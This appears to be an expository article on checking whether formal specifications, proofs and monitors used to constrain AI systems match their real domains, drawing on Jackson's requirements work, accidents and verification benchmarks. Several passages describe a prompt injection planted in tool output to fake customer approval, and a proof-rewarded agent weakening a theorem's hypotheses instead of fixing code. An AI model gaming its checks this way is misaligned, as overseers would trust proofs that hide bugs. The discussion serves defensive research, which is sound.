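# Checking that a formal specification fits its domain before an AI system is deployed under it

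## What does it mean for a formal structure to match a domain?

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules of meaning, what a system may or must do at its boundary with the world. Engineers have long written specifications for microchips and aircraft, and developers now write them for AI systems too, because a language model on its own offers no guarantee about what it will do next. A company that gives its staff a chatbot might turn the personnel handbook into logical rules and have a program check each of the chatbot's answers against them. The program can show that an answer obeys the rules, but it cannot show that the rules mean what the handbook means, however many answers it checks.

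Formally constrained AI systems come in several kinds:

- A logic checker on a chatbot's answers translates each answer into formulas and compares them with a policy by means of a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
- A monitor on an agent's tool calls examines each action that a language model proposes, such as a refund or a changed booking, before the action takes effect; Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built one with rules in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs.
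- A shield overrides a controller's unsafe actions: it may mask a robot's dangerous moves or, as in *MENTOR* (2026), block an agent's tool call and suggest a repaired one.
- Generated code with a proof comes from a language model that writes a program together with a machine-checkable argument that the program satisfies its specification, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, does for published algorithms in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026).
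- A world model joined to a safety specification adds a mathematical description of the surroundings, so that a proof can cover the consequences of the system's actions as well as the actions.

In all of them, verification means showing that the system satisfies its specification. Validation means showing that the specification, together with its assumptions about the world, fits what people want and how the world is. A computer can in principle do all of verification, because the program and the specification are both formal objects, but validation always lies partly outside mathematics. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, argues that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches its user's intent, because people express that intent informally, in natural language.

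The tests of the Lean monitor give some idea of the distance between the two. Sankar and colleagues ran five language models on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, each with a written policy. Without the monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid. With it they carried out none, as the team had proved that the monitor admits a call only if the rules allow it. But when a language model judged the executed calls against the original written policy, it flagged 5.6% of the episodes in which the monitor simply refused forbidden calls, compared with 9.7% of those without the monitor. Some of the 5.6% may be the judge's own mistakes, since it can overlook evidence that the monitor checks and was one of the five models under test. But the team also had reason to expect some real violations, because it had formalised only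 the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

### The lift

The usual account in software engineering of what a successful validation must show goes back to Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on it through the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had sorted out basic questions such as who controls what. Their scheme has three parts, which Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* using the example of a lift.

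The requirement, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the world. For example, a lift should come to a floor when someone presses the button there, a condition that doesn't mention a computer.

The environment assumptions, E, are statements about the world that are true whatever the computer does. Jackson lists four for a lift on its way up:

- Once the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
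- The car can only travel vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below that floor to 0.25 inch above it.
- When the motor goes off during a climb, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The specification, S, is a condition on the events and states that the computer shares with the world. The computer can control the motor and read the sensors, but it has no direct access to the car's position, so S cannot refer to that position. In this case, S requires the computer to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait until the sensor at the requested floor comes on, and then switch the motor off.

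Jackson then asks for a deduction:

E, S ⊢ R

R must follow from E and S together. Here the deduction is simple arithmetic. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, the motor switches off, and the car rises 8 more inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. Jackson insists that the deduction use no further knowledge of the environment. If it depends on another fact about lifts, that fact belongs in E, where someone who knows lifts can check it.

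Now suppose that the winding gear wears and the car coasts 12 inches instead of 8. The car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and a passenger trips. The program has not changed and still satisfies S, and any proof of this still holds. Only E has become false, and nothing inside the computer registers the change.

There are also requirements that no specification can satisfy. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to write in logic, but ordinary lift equipment cannot distinguish between passengers, so no program could comply without new equipment. Similarly, a monitor on tool calls cannot enforce a rule that depends on a fact if neither the call nor the records behind it reveal that fact.

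### Is a cancelled flight a flight?

The deduction runs on symbols, which have no connection to lifts or airlines until someone supplies one. Grounding is the link between a formal term and the thing it stands for in the world. Jackson grounds a term with a "designation", which pairs it with an informal rule for recognising the thing. One of his examples is the term Mother(x, y). The rule "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, and "natural mother" leaves surrogacy open. "Genetic mother" is better, and good enough for most systems during their working life, which is all Jackson thinks one can ask of a recognition rule.

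Common words are often the worst choices for a specification's basic terms. Everybody at an airline uses the word "flight", but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, whether two different planes can fly two legs of one flight, or whether an airline can combine two flights into one. Jackson concludes that "flight" should not be a basic term in an airline system. Planes, take-offs and landings are easier to recognise, and he uses them to define a "trip" as a take-off and the next landing of the same plane. A rule about trips has a clear meaning in every case. A theorem prover would also accept a rule about flights, even though the scheduler and the person handling refunds would understand it differently.

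Poor grounding contributed to the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was actually detecting whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. According to Jackson, the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "valve shut" designated.

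The same problem arises with tool-using agents. A shop's policy may require the customer to have confirmed an exchange. In an attack that Sankar and colleagues describe, text planted in a tool's output claims that the customer has already approved. Their monitor ignores that text because it counts an exchange as "confirmed" only when the customer has approved that exact proposal on a trusted screen. *MENTOR* uses a language model as a "labeler" at runtime because the task and some tool outputs are in natural language. Its rules are exact, but their grounding can be no more reliable than the labeler.

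### Three places where a match can fail

A proof about software establishes that the software satisfies the specification S. For the requirement R to hold as well, it must follow from S and the assumptions about the world, E, and it must be about the right things. So a mismatch can be in the terms, the rules, or the assumptions about the world.

The terms fail when a symbol stands for something other than what its readers suppose, as with the valve. The rules fail when the assumptions are true and the terms are well grounded, but satisfying S still doesn't give people what they wanted, perhaps because someone left out an exception or wrote "or" instead of "and". The assumptions fail when E is false, as when the lift's gear has worn and the assumed stopping distance is no longer right.

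False assumptions about a domain can look harmless when written down. In *From Worlds to Machines*, an essay on Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its own handbrake. The designers want the brake to release when the driver wants to start, but the software cannot detect what the driver wants. They assume that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, and that pressing it raises the engine speed, so they make the software release the brake when engine speed rises. On a hot day, the air conditioning comes on and also raises the engine speed, and the brake releases with nobody pressing the accelerator. Van Lamsweerde also describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. He suggests that the serious incident that followed may have come from an unstated assumption that a plane's wheels turn exactly when it is moving along the runway, which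 is false when the tyres slide on a film of water.

The Airbus case could also be described as a fault in the terms, with "wheels turning" standing in for "on the runway". The line between definitions and claims about the world can be moved, but it matters on which side a statement falls. In Jackson's warehouse example, the expected stock of an item is defined as everything received minus everything issued. This cannot be false, because it is a definition. But saying that the actual stock equals the expected stock is a claim about the world, and it amounts to saying that nobody steals. An engineer who uses one symbol for both has assumed there is no theft without writing the assumption down, so no reviewer will question it.

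Proofs about AI-written code also depend on how well a formal structure matches its domain. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow that translates a program and the documentation of the libraries it calls into a formal language, then searches for a proof there. The paper does not claim end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally established all of the translations or the description of the environment.

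### A worked example: parental leave

Take one sentence from a personnel handbook: full-time staff with at least 12 months of service may take parental leave. A version of this rule appears in AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, part of the manual for a logic checker that Amazon's cloud business sells. Three variables are enough: isFullTime (true or false), tenureMonths (a whole number) and eligible (true or false). The obvious translation is

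isFullTime and tenureMonths ≥ 12 ⇒ eligible

where the arrow means "if … then". Consider a full-time employee with 3 months of service. The "if" part is false, and logic counts an if-then statement with a false "if" part as true whatever follows. So the rule is satisfied when this employee is ineligible, and equally satisfied when someone marks the employee eligible. A checker with only this rule has no basis for rejecting a chatbot that promises leave to a newcomer. The rule is too permissive: it accepts behaviour that nobody wanted.

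The translator has arguably made no mistake. The handbook sentence does not contain the word "only". Readers supply it, because they know what eligibility rules are for, and a solver does not. The repair is to make the rule run both ways:

eligible ⇔ isFullTime and tenureMonths ≥ 12

This is the old rule plus its converse, that anyone eligible must be full-time with at least 12 months. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends writing conditional rules in if-then form, so an author who follows it needs both halves. But if another page of the handbook grants leave to part-time staff after three years, the "only" was wrong, and the two-way rule will wrongly exclude them.

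A smaller slip can also make a rule too strict, so that it rejects behaviour people wanted. Suppose the author writes tenureMonths > 12 instead of ≥ 12. Under the two-way rule, this excludes everyone with exactly 12 completed months. The difference is easy to miss. In the same AWS guide, a comment describes the rule as covering employees with "12+ months", but the formula beneath it requires more than 12. Each employee is at exactly 12 completed months for only one month, so a test with tenures of 3 and 24 months will never reveal the error.

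| Employee | What the handbook intends | One-way rule, ≥ 12 | Two-way rule, ≥ 12 | Two-way rule, > 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 3 months | not eligible | either answer passes | not eligible | not eligible |
| Full-time, exactly 12 months | eligible | eligible | eligible | not eligible |
| Full-time, 24 months | eligible | eligible | eligible | eligible |
| Part-time, 24 months | not eligible | either answer passes | not eligible | not eligible |

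Authors sometimes knowingly write rules that are stricter than the written policy. Sankar and colleagues wrote two such rules in Lean, and of the 1,702 calls that their monitor blocked in the customer-service tests, 164 were blocked only by those two rules.

Grounding can fail even when the two-way rule is correct. An employee writes, "I've been working here for 2 years full-time", and asks whether they qualify for leave. The chatbot correctly answers yes. A language model then translates the exchange into values for the solver's variables, but sets tenureMonths to 2 instead of 24. Since 2 is less than the required 12, the checker rejects the correct answer. If the chatbot had wrongly said no, the checker would have certified that answer as proved. In both cases, every step after the translation is correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* likewise states that the solver's verdict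 is reliable if the translation is. The recommended fix is a fuller description of the variable, with its unit and the conversion from years to months, which is a designation in Jackson's sense.

Even then, the result depends on an assumption about the world, that the employee has reported their length of service correctly. If an employee with two months of service claims two years, the solver will prove that they are eligible.

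### Why "sound" and "complete" are best avoided

Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses to describe whether a specification accepts too much or too little. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for generated code with proofs, calls a specification sound if it admits only correct programs and complete if it admits all correct programs. Lahiri calls a specification correct, "or sound", if it accepts the right outputs in a set of tests, and measures its completeness as the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. The specification "true", which accepts everything, is therefore complete but unsound by the *VERINA* definitions, while by Lahiri's it is sound and scores zero for completeness.

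| Fault | Ye and colleagues | Lahiri |
|---|---|---|
| Too permissive | unsound | incomplete |
| Too strict | incomplete | incorrect, or unsound |

AWS uses "sound" in another sense when it describes its validation step as mathematically sound. The word here describes the solver's reasoning, not the policy. A solver can reason correctly from a specification that is unsound in either of the other senses.

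The terms "too permissive" and "too strict" are safer, provided that they describe the system's behaviour and not its inputs. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a program removes the item at position k from a list, and the specification should cover every position that exists. Suppose the list has five items, numbered 0 to 4, and the author writes a condition that covers only positions 0 to 3. The condition on inputs is now tighter, but the specification as a whole is too permissive, because it allows the program to do anything when k is 4. Environment assumptions work the same way, because each one an author adds to E removes a situation in which the guarantee must hold.

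## How can every proof succeed while the specification is wrong?

A proof checker takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, and reports whether the proof establishes the statement. It does not take as input the requirement that the statement is meant to express. Supplying that requirement would mean writing it in a formal language, which would produce another specification that might be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, name two questions that a checker therefore leaves open: whether the formal model represents the implementation, and whether the specification describes what people want.

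These questions matter even when a prover checks everything an AI writes. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had a coding agent write security software and contracts stating what each part of the code must do. A prover checked the result after every edit, but several critical defects remained despite the proofs.

A specification can be wrong in at least seven ways even when every proof succeeds and the checker makes no mistakes.

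### Impossible hypotheses

As with the parental-leave rule, an if-then statement holds automatically when its "if" part is false, and some "if" parts can never be true. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a clear case of this while testing autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language by an AI model. They took correct steps of mathematical reasoning, altered them so that they became wrong, and gave both versions to several translators. One correct step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45. Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, and 9 × 5 is 45. The altered step had 51 instead. A translator called Kimina turned it into this Lean statement:

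theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), so 3^x can be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. The hypothesis h is therefore impossible, and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one. In the correct version, Kimina had made x a real number, and 3^x equals 5 when x is about 1.465. If Kimina had also made x a real number in the altered version, Lean could have refuted the step.

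Lean accepts the theorem because its proof is valid. Lean's developers could hardly forbid impossible hypotheses, since proofs by contradiction rely on them. But someone using Lean to find errors in an AI model's reasoning would see this wrong step marked as proved.

Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for cases where a translator turns a wrong input into a true formal statement. All four of the specially trained translators they tested did this often, and general-purpose models did it less. A translator can also produce a true statement by fixing the mistake. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, experts judged that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. One common cause was that the translator corrected a student's small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose.

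Assumptions about the world can also contradict each other. The assumptions for Jackson's lift already include that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. Suppose a second engineer adds the assumption that it stops dead. Both can't be true of the same climb, so a prover can now derive that the car stops level with the floor and also that it stops a yard above it. An engineer who asks only for the first result will get a valid proof and no sign of the contradiction. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) teach students in their university course, *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, to show separately that the assumptions and the specification can all be true together.

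### A conclusion that demands too little

Even when a specification's hypotheses can be satisfied, its conclusion may require almost nothing. For example, a specification for a program that sorts a list might require only that the output be in ascending order. A verifier will correctly pass a program that discards the list and returns 1, 2, 3, or one that returns an empty list, because both outputs meet that requirement.

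Even a condition that looks strong can hold trivially if the model never reaches a situation where it could fail. Suppose a developer proves that no refund exceeds the price paid, but a mistake in the model of the shop prevents it from ever issuing refunds. The proof covers every state of the model, but it holds trivially because none of those states contains a refund.

Testing a translator on both valid and invalid steps doesn't rule out this fault. Cornish and colleagues imagine a translator that turns every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1". Lean can prove the first and refute the second, so the translator gets a perfect score even though it discards almost everything in the input.

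A proof may establish a substantial property that is still not the one users assume. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone must decide whether to prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or something else. A queue with a proof of memory safety may still release items in the wrong order. If the developer then announces a "formally verified queue", users can't tell which property the proof covers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using such phrases and always name the properties they have verified.

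### A requirement nobody wrote down

*Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Hollander suspects that nobody had considered that a robot could be dangerous by doing nothing. Rules about speed and collisions would not have helped, since a stationary robot can obey all of them.

A verification tool gives one result for each property that someone has written. A missing property produces no result, so the report can look the same as it would for a complete specification. Such a gap can go unnoticed for a long time. Spectre and Meltdown are processor weaknesses that let one program infer another's secrets from traces left in the cache, a small fast memory. Hollander notes that this danger stayed hidden for about 20 years, even though engineers often verify security formally.

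Hollander's company, Foretellix, makes tools for testing autonomous vehicles, so he has a commercial interest in the view that specifications need heavy testing. His examples support a more modest point, that missing requirements look obvious once found but nobody can list them all in advance. For example, the people writing a self-driving car's specification may not think of the car crossing from a country that drives on the left into one that drives on the right.

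Changing a system or moving it to a new place can also create requirements that its old specification didn't need to cover, and the old proofs will still succeed without them.

### The landing at Warsaw

A proof starts from its environment assumptions, so it cannot show that one of them is false. The best-known example is the Airbus landing that van Lamsweerde mentions. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an A320, ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger.

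Atlee and colleagues present a simplified version for students, in which the software makes reverse thrust available exactly when sensors detect that the wheels are turning. This version makes the same assumption about turning wheels that van Lamsweerde suggested.

The real logic was more complicated, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The plane had three means of braking, each with its own conditions:

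- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, extended only if both main landing legs had compressed shock absorbers, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg.
- The thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Wheel speed made no difference.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, depended on wheel speed at both legs and not on the shock absorbers.

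The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They banked the plane to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the wings were still carrying much of the plane's weight. The left leg did not come down firmly enough to compress its shock absorber until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The pilot also tried the wheel brakes, which did not work until about four seconds after the left leg was down. The plane left the runway at 72 knots, and the commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres more to stop.

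The wet runway affected these signals unequally. The left shock absorber stayed extended because of the speed, the remaining lift and the bank, not the water. But a tyre on a film of water may fail to spin up. Because of the water, the high speed and the wear on three of the four main tyres, the commission thought the plane was probably aquaplaning from the beginning of its roll. Aquaplaning may explain the further delay of the wheel brakes. Sliding also reduced the braking force once the brakes were on, most of all near the end of the runway.

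The lock was meant to prevent reverse thrust in the air, where it can be disastrous. Its designers in effect assumed that a plane that needs to brake is resting firmly on both legs, or at least has fast-spinning wheels on both sides. The commission's report mentions no formal proof of the logic. If someone had proved that the reversers never deploy unless both shock absorbers are compressed, the proof would have been correct, and nothing that happened at Warsaw would have contradicted it.

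The commission named the crew's decisions as the main cause. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, well over the limit of 10, and the crew's instruments displayed it. They could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also found that the crew were influenced by the design of the braking logic and by an operating manual that said too little about how extra speed lengthens a landing. It recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency whatever the sensors detect. So the accident is good evidence that a false assumption can disable a safeguard that is working as designed, but weaker evidence that such an assumption causes accidents by itself.

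Some assumptions stop being true once the system goes into service. Jackson insists that assumptions must describe the world as it will be when the machine is running, and warns that traffic patterns and human habits are very hard to predict. Hollander gives the example of the bridge to Malmö, whose designers failed to anticipate how the bridge itself would change people's use of it. A refund policy that depends on how many customers ask for refunds today may stop working once an AI agent makes asking effortless.

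### Terms attached to the wrong thing

Every formula and calculation may be right even when the grounding is wrong. Hollander recalls a military targeting device that reset its GPS coordinates after a battery change, so soldiers called a fatal air strike on themselves. The coordinates were well formed, and the strike would have satisfied a rule that it must go to the coordinates on the device. A checker has no access to what a number refers to, so it cannot distinguish the enemy's position from the soldiers' own.

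Human reviewers often miss the problem too. Jackson explains that when a document doesn't define its basic terms, readers guess the meanings from ordinary language. If a statement then looks false, they tend to adjust the guess instead of questioning the statement, and they object only when they run out of plausible readings. Two reviewers can therefore approve the same rule while reading it differently, and neither has any reason to discuss it with the other.

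### A model of the textbook

Engineers often prove things about a model of a program instead of the program itself, and AI now writes many of these models. *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, written for SIGOPS by the team behind SysMoBench, a benchmark for this task, gives an example. The team asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to describe part of Etcd in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. Etcd is a data store that keeps copies on several servers and uses a published method called Raft to keep them in agreement. Claude's description passed the syntax check and ran through the model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach. But the description was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd, so anything the model checker established applied to Raft as published and not necessarily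 to Etcd.

The team found subtler errors in a model of ZooKeeper, another system in which servers elect a leader. Suppose server B votes for A and then, in a new round, for C. ZooKeeper's code keeps one vote per server, so the vote for C overwrites the vote for A. The AI's model added each vote to a set and kept both. The vote count can then reach a majority that the real servers would never have.

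The same model also left out states that the real system enters in every election. When a server receives a message from a later round, the code first moves the server to that round and then processes the message. The AI's model merged these steps into one condition that prevented the server from handling the message. Extra states, like those with two votes from B, tend to cause false alarms, which someone will probably investigate. Missing states are more dangerous because checking the model can never reveal a fault that occurs only in them.

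Leading models wrote specifications with near-perfect syntax but averaged about 46% on agreement with the running code. The team has since built a specialised agent, Specula, that gets full marks on the same tasks.

A formal model can be very useful for finding bugs even if it may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The formal model was the AI's interpretation of the code and might have left out an error path. That matters little when the AI reports a bug, because a programmer can check the code for it. But if the AI reports that it has proved there are no bugs, the programmer has no particular place in the code to check. The programmer then has to trust the formal model or find a way to compare it with the code, such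 as running both on the same inputs.

### Pressure to weaken the statement

An AI agent rewarded for a successful proof can get the reward without making the code correct. Suppose it must prove that a shop's refunds never exceed the price paid, but the code sometimes refunds too much on orders with several items. The agent can fix the code, or it can add a hypothesis that every order has one item. The prover reports success in both cases, but the bug remains in the second.

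Tolmach and Klaus argue from incentives that agents will be drawn to the second course, but they document no case of an agent choosing it for that reason. Kimina's natural number is not one, because Kimina wrote only the statement and had no proof to complete. Some indirect evidence comes from Cornish and colleagues, who found that the specially trained translators best at turning correct steps into provable statements were also the most likely to make wrong steps provable. We would expect this if training had favoured provable output, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

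Researchers used to have a social safeguard against trivial theorems. Keles points out that when a team announced a verified compiler, its reputation depended on having proved something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed the work and built on it. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. Reviewers cannot examine that much work as carefully.

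A technical safeguard is to fix the statement before the proving starts. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents produced a Lean proof of the theorem, and a separate program confirmed that the statement they proved matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The agents therefore could not have succeeded by proving something easier. This check needs a trusted statement to compare with, which Mathlib does not have for a domain such as a shop's refund policy.

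### Bugs in the proof checker

All seven mechanisms can occur even when the proof checker works perfectly. A faulty checker is a separate problem, because the specification may be right but the proof doesn't show that the system meets it. Lean had such a fault in its kernel, the part that does the final check on proofs, until a release on 28 July (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", and therefore of any theorem.

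A second checker, written independently, may reject a bogus proof that the first one accepted, but it won't help if the specification is wrong. For example, Kimina's theorem about 3^x has a valid proof, so any correct checker will accept it.

| Mechanism | Visible symptom, if any | Kind of check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible hypotheses | Sometimes a suspiciously short proof | Look for one case that satisfies all the hypotheses, or try to prove that they contradict each other |
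| Conclusion too weak | None | Try deliberately wrong outputs and see whether the specification rejects them |
| Requirement never written | None before an incident | Varied simulations, incident records, and questions to people who work in the domain |
| False environment assumption | None in the proof; field measurements may conflict with the assumption | Measure the assumed facts, including in unusual conditions, and keep measuring after deployment |
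| Wrong grounding | A recorded value that disagrees with the thing itself | Write down what each term stands for, and compare recorded values with the world |
| Model of a textbook design | A close resemblance to a published specification | Compare the model with recorded runs of the real system |
| Statement weakened by the prover | A difference between the statement requested and the one proved | Compare the proved statement with a trusted one that the prover cannot edit |

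## How often do specifications miss what was meant?

Evidence on human-written specifications comes from audits of a few verified systems and attacks on others. It shows where faults lie but gives no percentages. Studies of AI-written specifications usually report percentages because they use a fixed number of tasks, but each study counts something different.

### Three verified distributed systems

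For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data. IronFleet uses a published method called Multi-Paxos to keep the copies in agreement, and Verdi uses another called Raft. Chapar gives a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect before its cause. Each system had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

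The team read the code and specifications, listed what each system seemed to assume, and tested those assumptions. They ran the servers while a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs and failures, interfered with the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. They counted a bug if it made a server misbehave or weakened what the verification guaranteed. The developers confirmed or fixed nearly all of the reported bugs.

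They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool pass an incorrect program. The other two were in the specifications. The team found no bugs in the protocols themselves, although it searched for them specifically. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have prevented such bugs in the part they covered.

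The shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server relied on a single call to the operating system to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when the network delivered a request in pieces. Chapar's algorithm relied on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update on top of a newer one. In the team's test, a client could then read a reply but not the request that had prompted it, which violated Chapar's guarantee.

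One of the two specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification left out the requirement to carry out each request exactly once. If the network duplicated a request, a server could act on it twice and the proof would still hold. MIT's lecture notes on the audit, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, use this kind of case to teach that a specification may promise too little or too much. The other bug was in a test case and undermined a guarantee for Chapar's client programs.

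We cannot estimate from sixteen bugs in three research prototypes what fraction of verified systems have a wrong specification, and Fonseca and colleagues urge care in generalising. The bugs' locations are more informative. All sixteen were in the specifications, shims and auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs assumed to be correct.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

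WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point agree on a fresh encryption key through a four-message handshake. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) presented an attack on this handshake, which was then 14 years old. Until then, nobody had found an attack on it other than guessing passwords, and researchers had proved it secure. Vanhoef's slides of the same title (2017) list two results, that the negotiated key is secret and that the protocol that encrypts data with it is secure.

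A device encrypts each packet using the key and a nonce, a number that it should never use twice with the same key. If the access point receives no answer to the third handshake message, it sends the message again, and an attacker can cause this by blocking the answer. A vulnerable device then installs the same key a second time and resets its nonces, so the next packets reuse earlier combinations of key and nonce. An attacker can exploit the repetition to decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key.

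Both proofs remained correct. The handshake proof established that the key stays secret, but it did not cover how often a device installs the key. The encryption proof assumed that nonces do not repeat, and nobody had shown that the handshake ensured this. In a later formal model, which allowed attackers to exploit repeated nonces, the attack appeared whenever the researchers left out the countermeasures.

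Proofs still miss serious defects in newer software, as they did in Philipp's AI-written security code.

### Translating mathematics

Textbook mathematics should be an easy case for a translator, since the wording is careful and experts largely agree on what it means. Cornish and colleagues' test of silent correction, which produced the example with 3^x, used 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 wrote the false version of each step, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute the translations of both versions. Three outcomes counted as faults:

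- The prover refuted the translation of a correct step.
- The prover proved the translation of a false step.
- The translator produced nothing that Lean could process.

Four human annotators checked the alterations by labelling 219 items, and they agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of them about whether the altered step was false. Humans did not judge the translations.

The translators were four small models trained for the task (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). Cornish and colleagues found that, among the specially trained models, Goedel had the fewest faults overall but the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder of the four problem sets. Someone choosing among those four models by overall score would therefore have picked the one most likely to hide an error on the harder sets. Opus 4.7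 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had fewer faults overall than Goedel on every set, mainly because they silently corrected much less.

The type of error also mattered. In a second run, a simple program altered the steps, for example by changing the last number in a step. The share of false steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. The team thinks crude errors are easier for a strong model to notice and repair. Some altered steps may have remained true by accident, but that would have affected all four specially trained translators, and the share rose by at most 5 points for the others.

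*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) checked meaning more directly. AI systems translated the statements of theorems from graduate textbooks in analysis, topology and algebra into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In the first version of the study, which used 400 statements, 89.5% of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2 compiled, and 60.5% passed. In the revised version, which used 227 statements, 87.2% compiled and 57.7% passed.

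The judges rejected 67 translations that compiled. Human reviewers examined all of them and confirmed 54 as translation errors, so 23.8% of the theorems had been translated into valid Lean with a different meaning.

Under one of these theorems, a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook version implicitly requires every matrix in the set to have an inverse. Mathlib instead defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. So a set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis of the translation, but it does not contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 and Gemini gave it 10. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

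Letting a model run Lean and read the error messages produced many more translations that the judges passed, but also more that compiled and were wrong. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote translations that compiled for 54 of the 227 statements, and the judges passed 45. With Lean's feedback, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. Lean reports an error when a statement is badly formed, but not when a well-formed statement expresses the wrong theorem.

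Newer models did much better. With one attempt at each statement and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted 83.3% of the translations from each model. It had accepted only 20.7% of its own one-attempt translations.

The judge rejected 54 of the two newer models' compiling translations. (By coincidence, people also confirmed 54 errors for the older agent.) Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the benchmark's statements, and 7 to both.

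The newer models' errors are probably much rarer than the agent's, though there are reasons for caution. Opus reviewed some of its own work, and on earlier translations the same procedure had missed about one in six of the errors that people had found. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

Zhang and colleagues explain with a short formula why a judge's rejections mean less as translators improve. Let *e* be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, *f* the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and *m* the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

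e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

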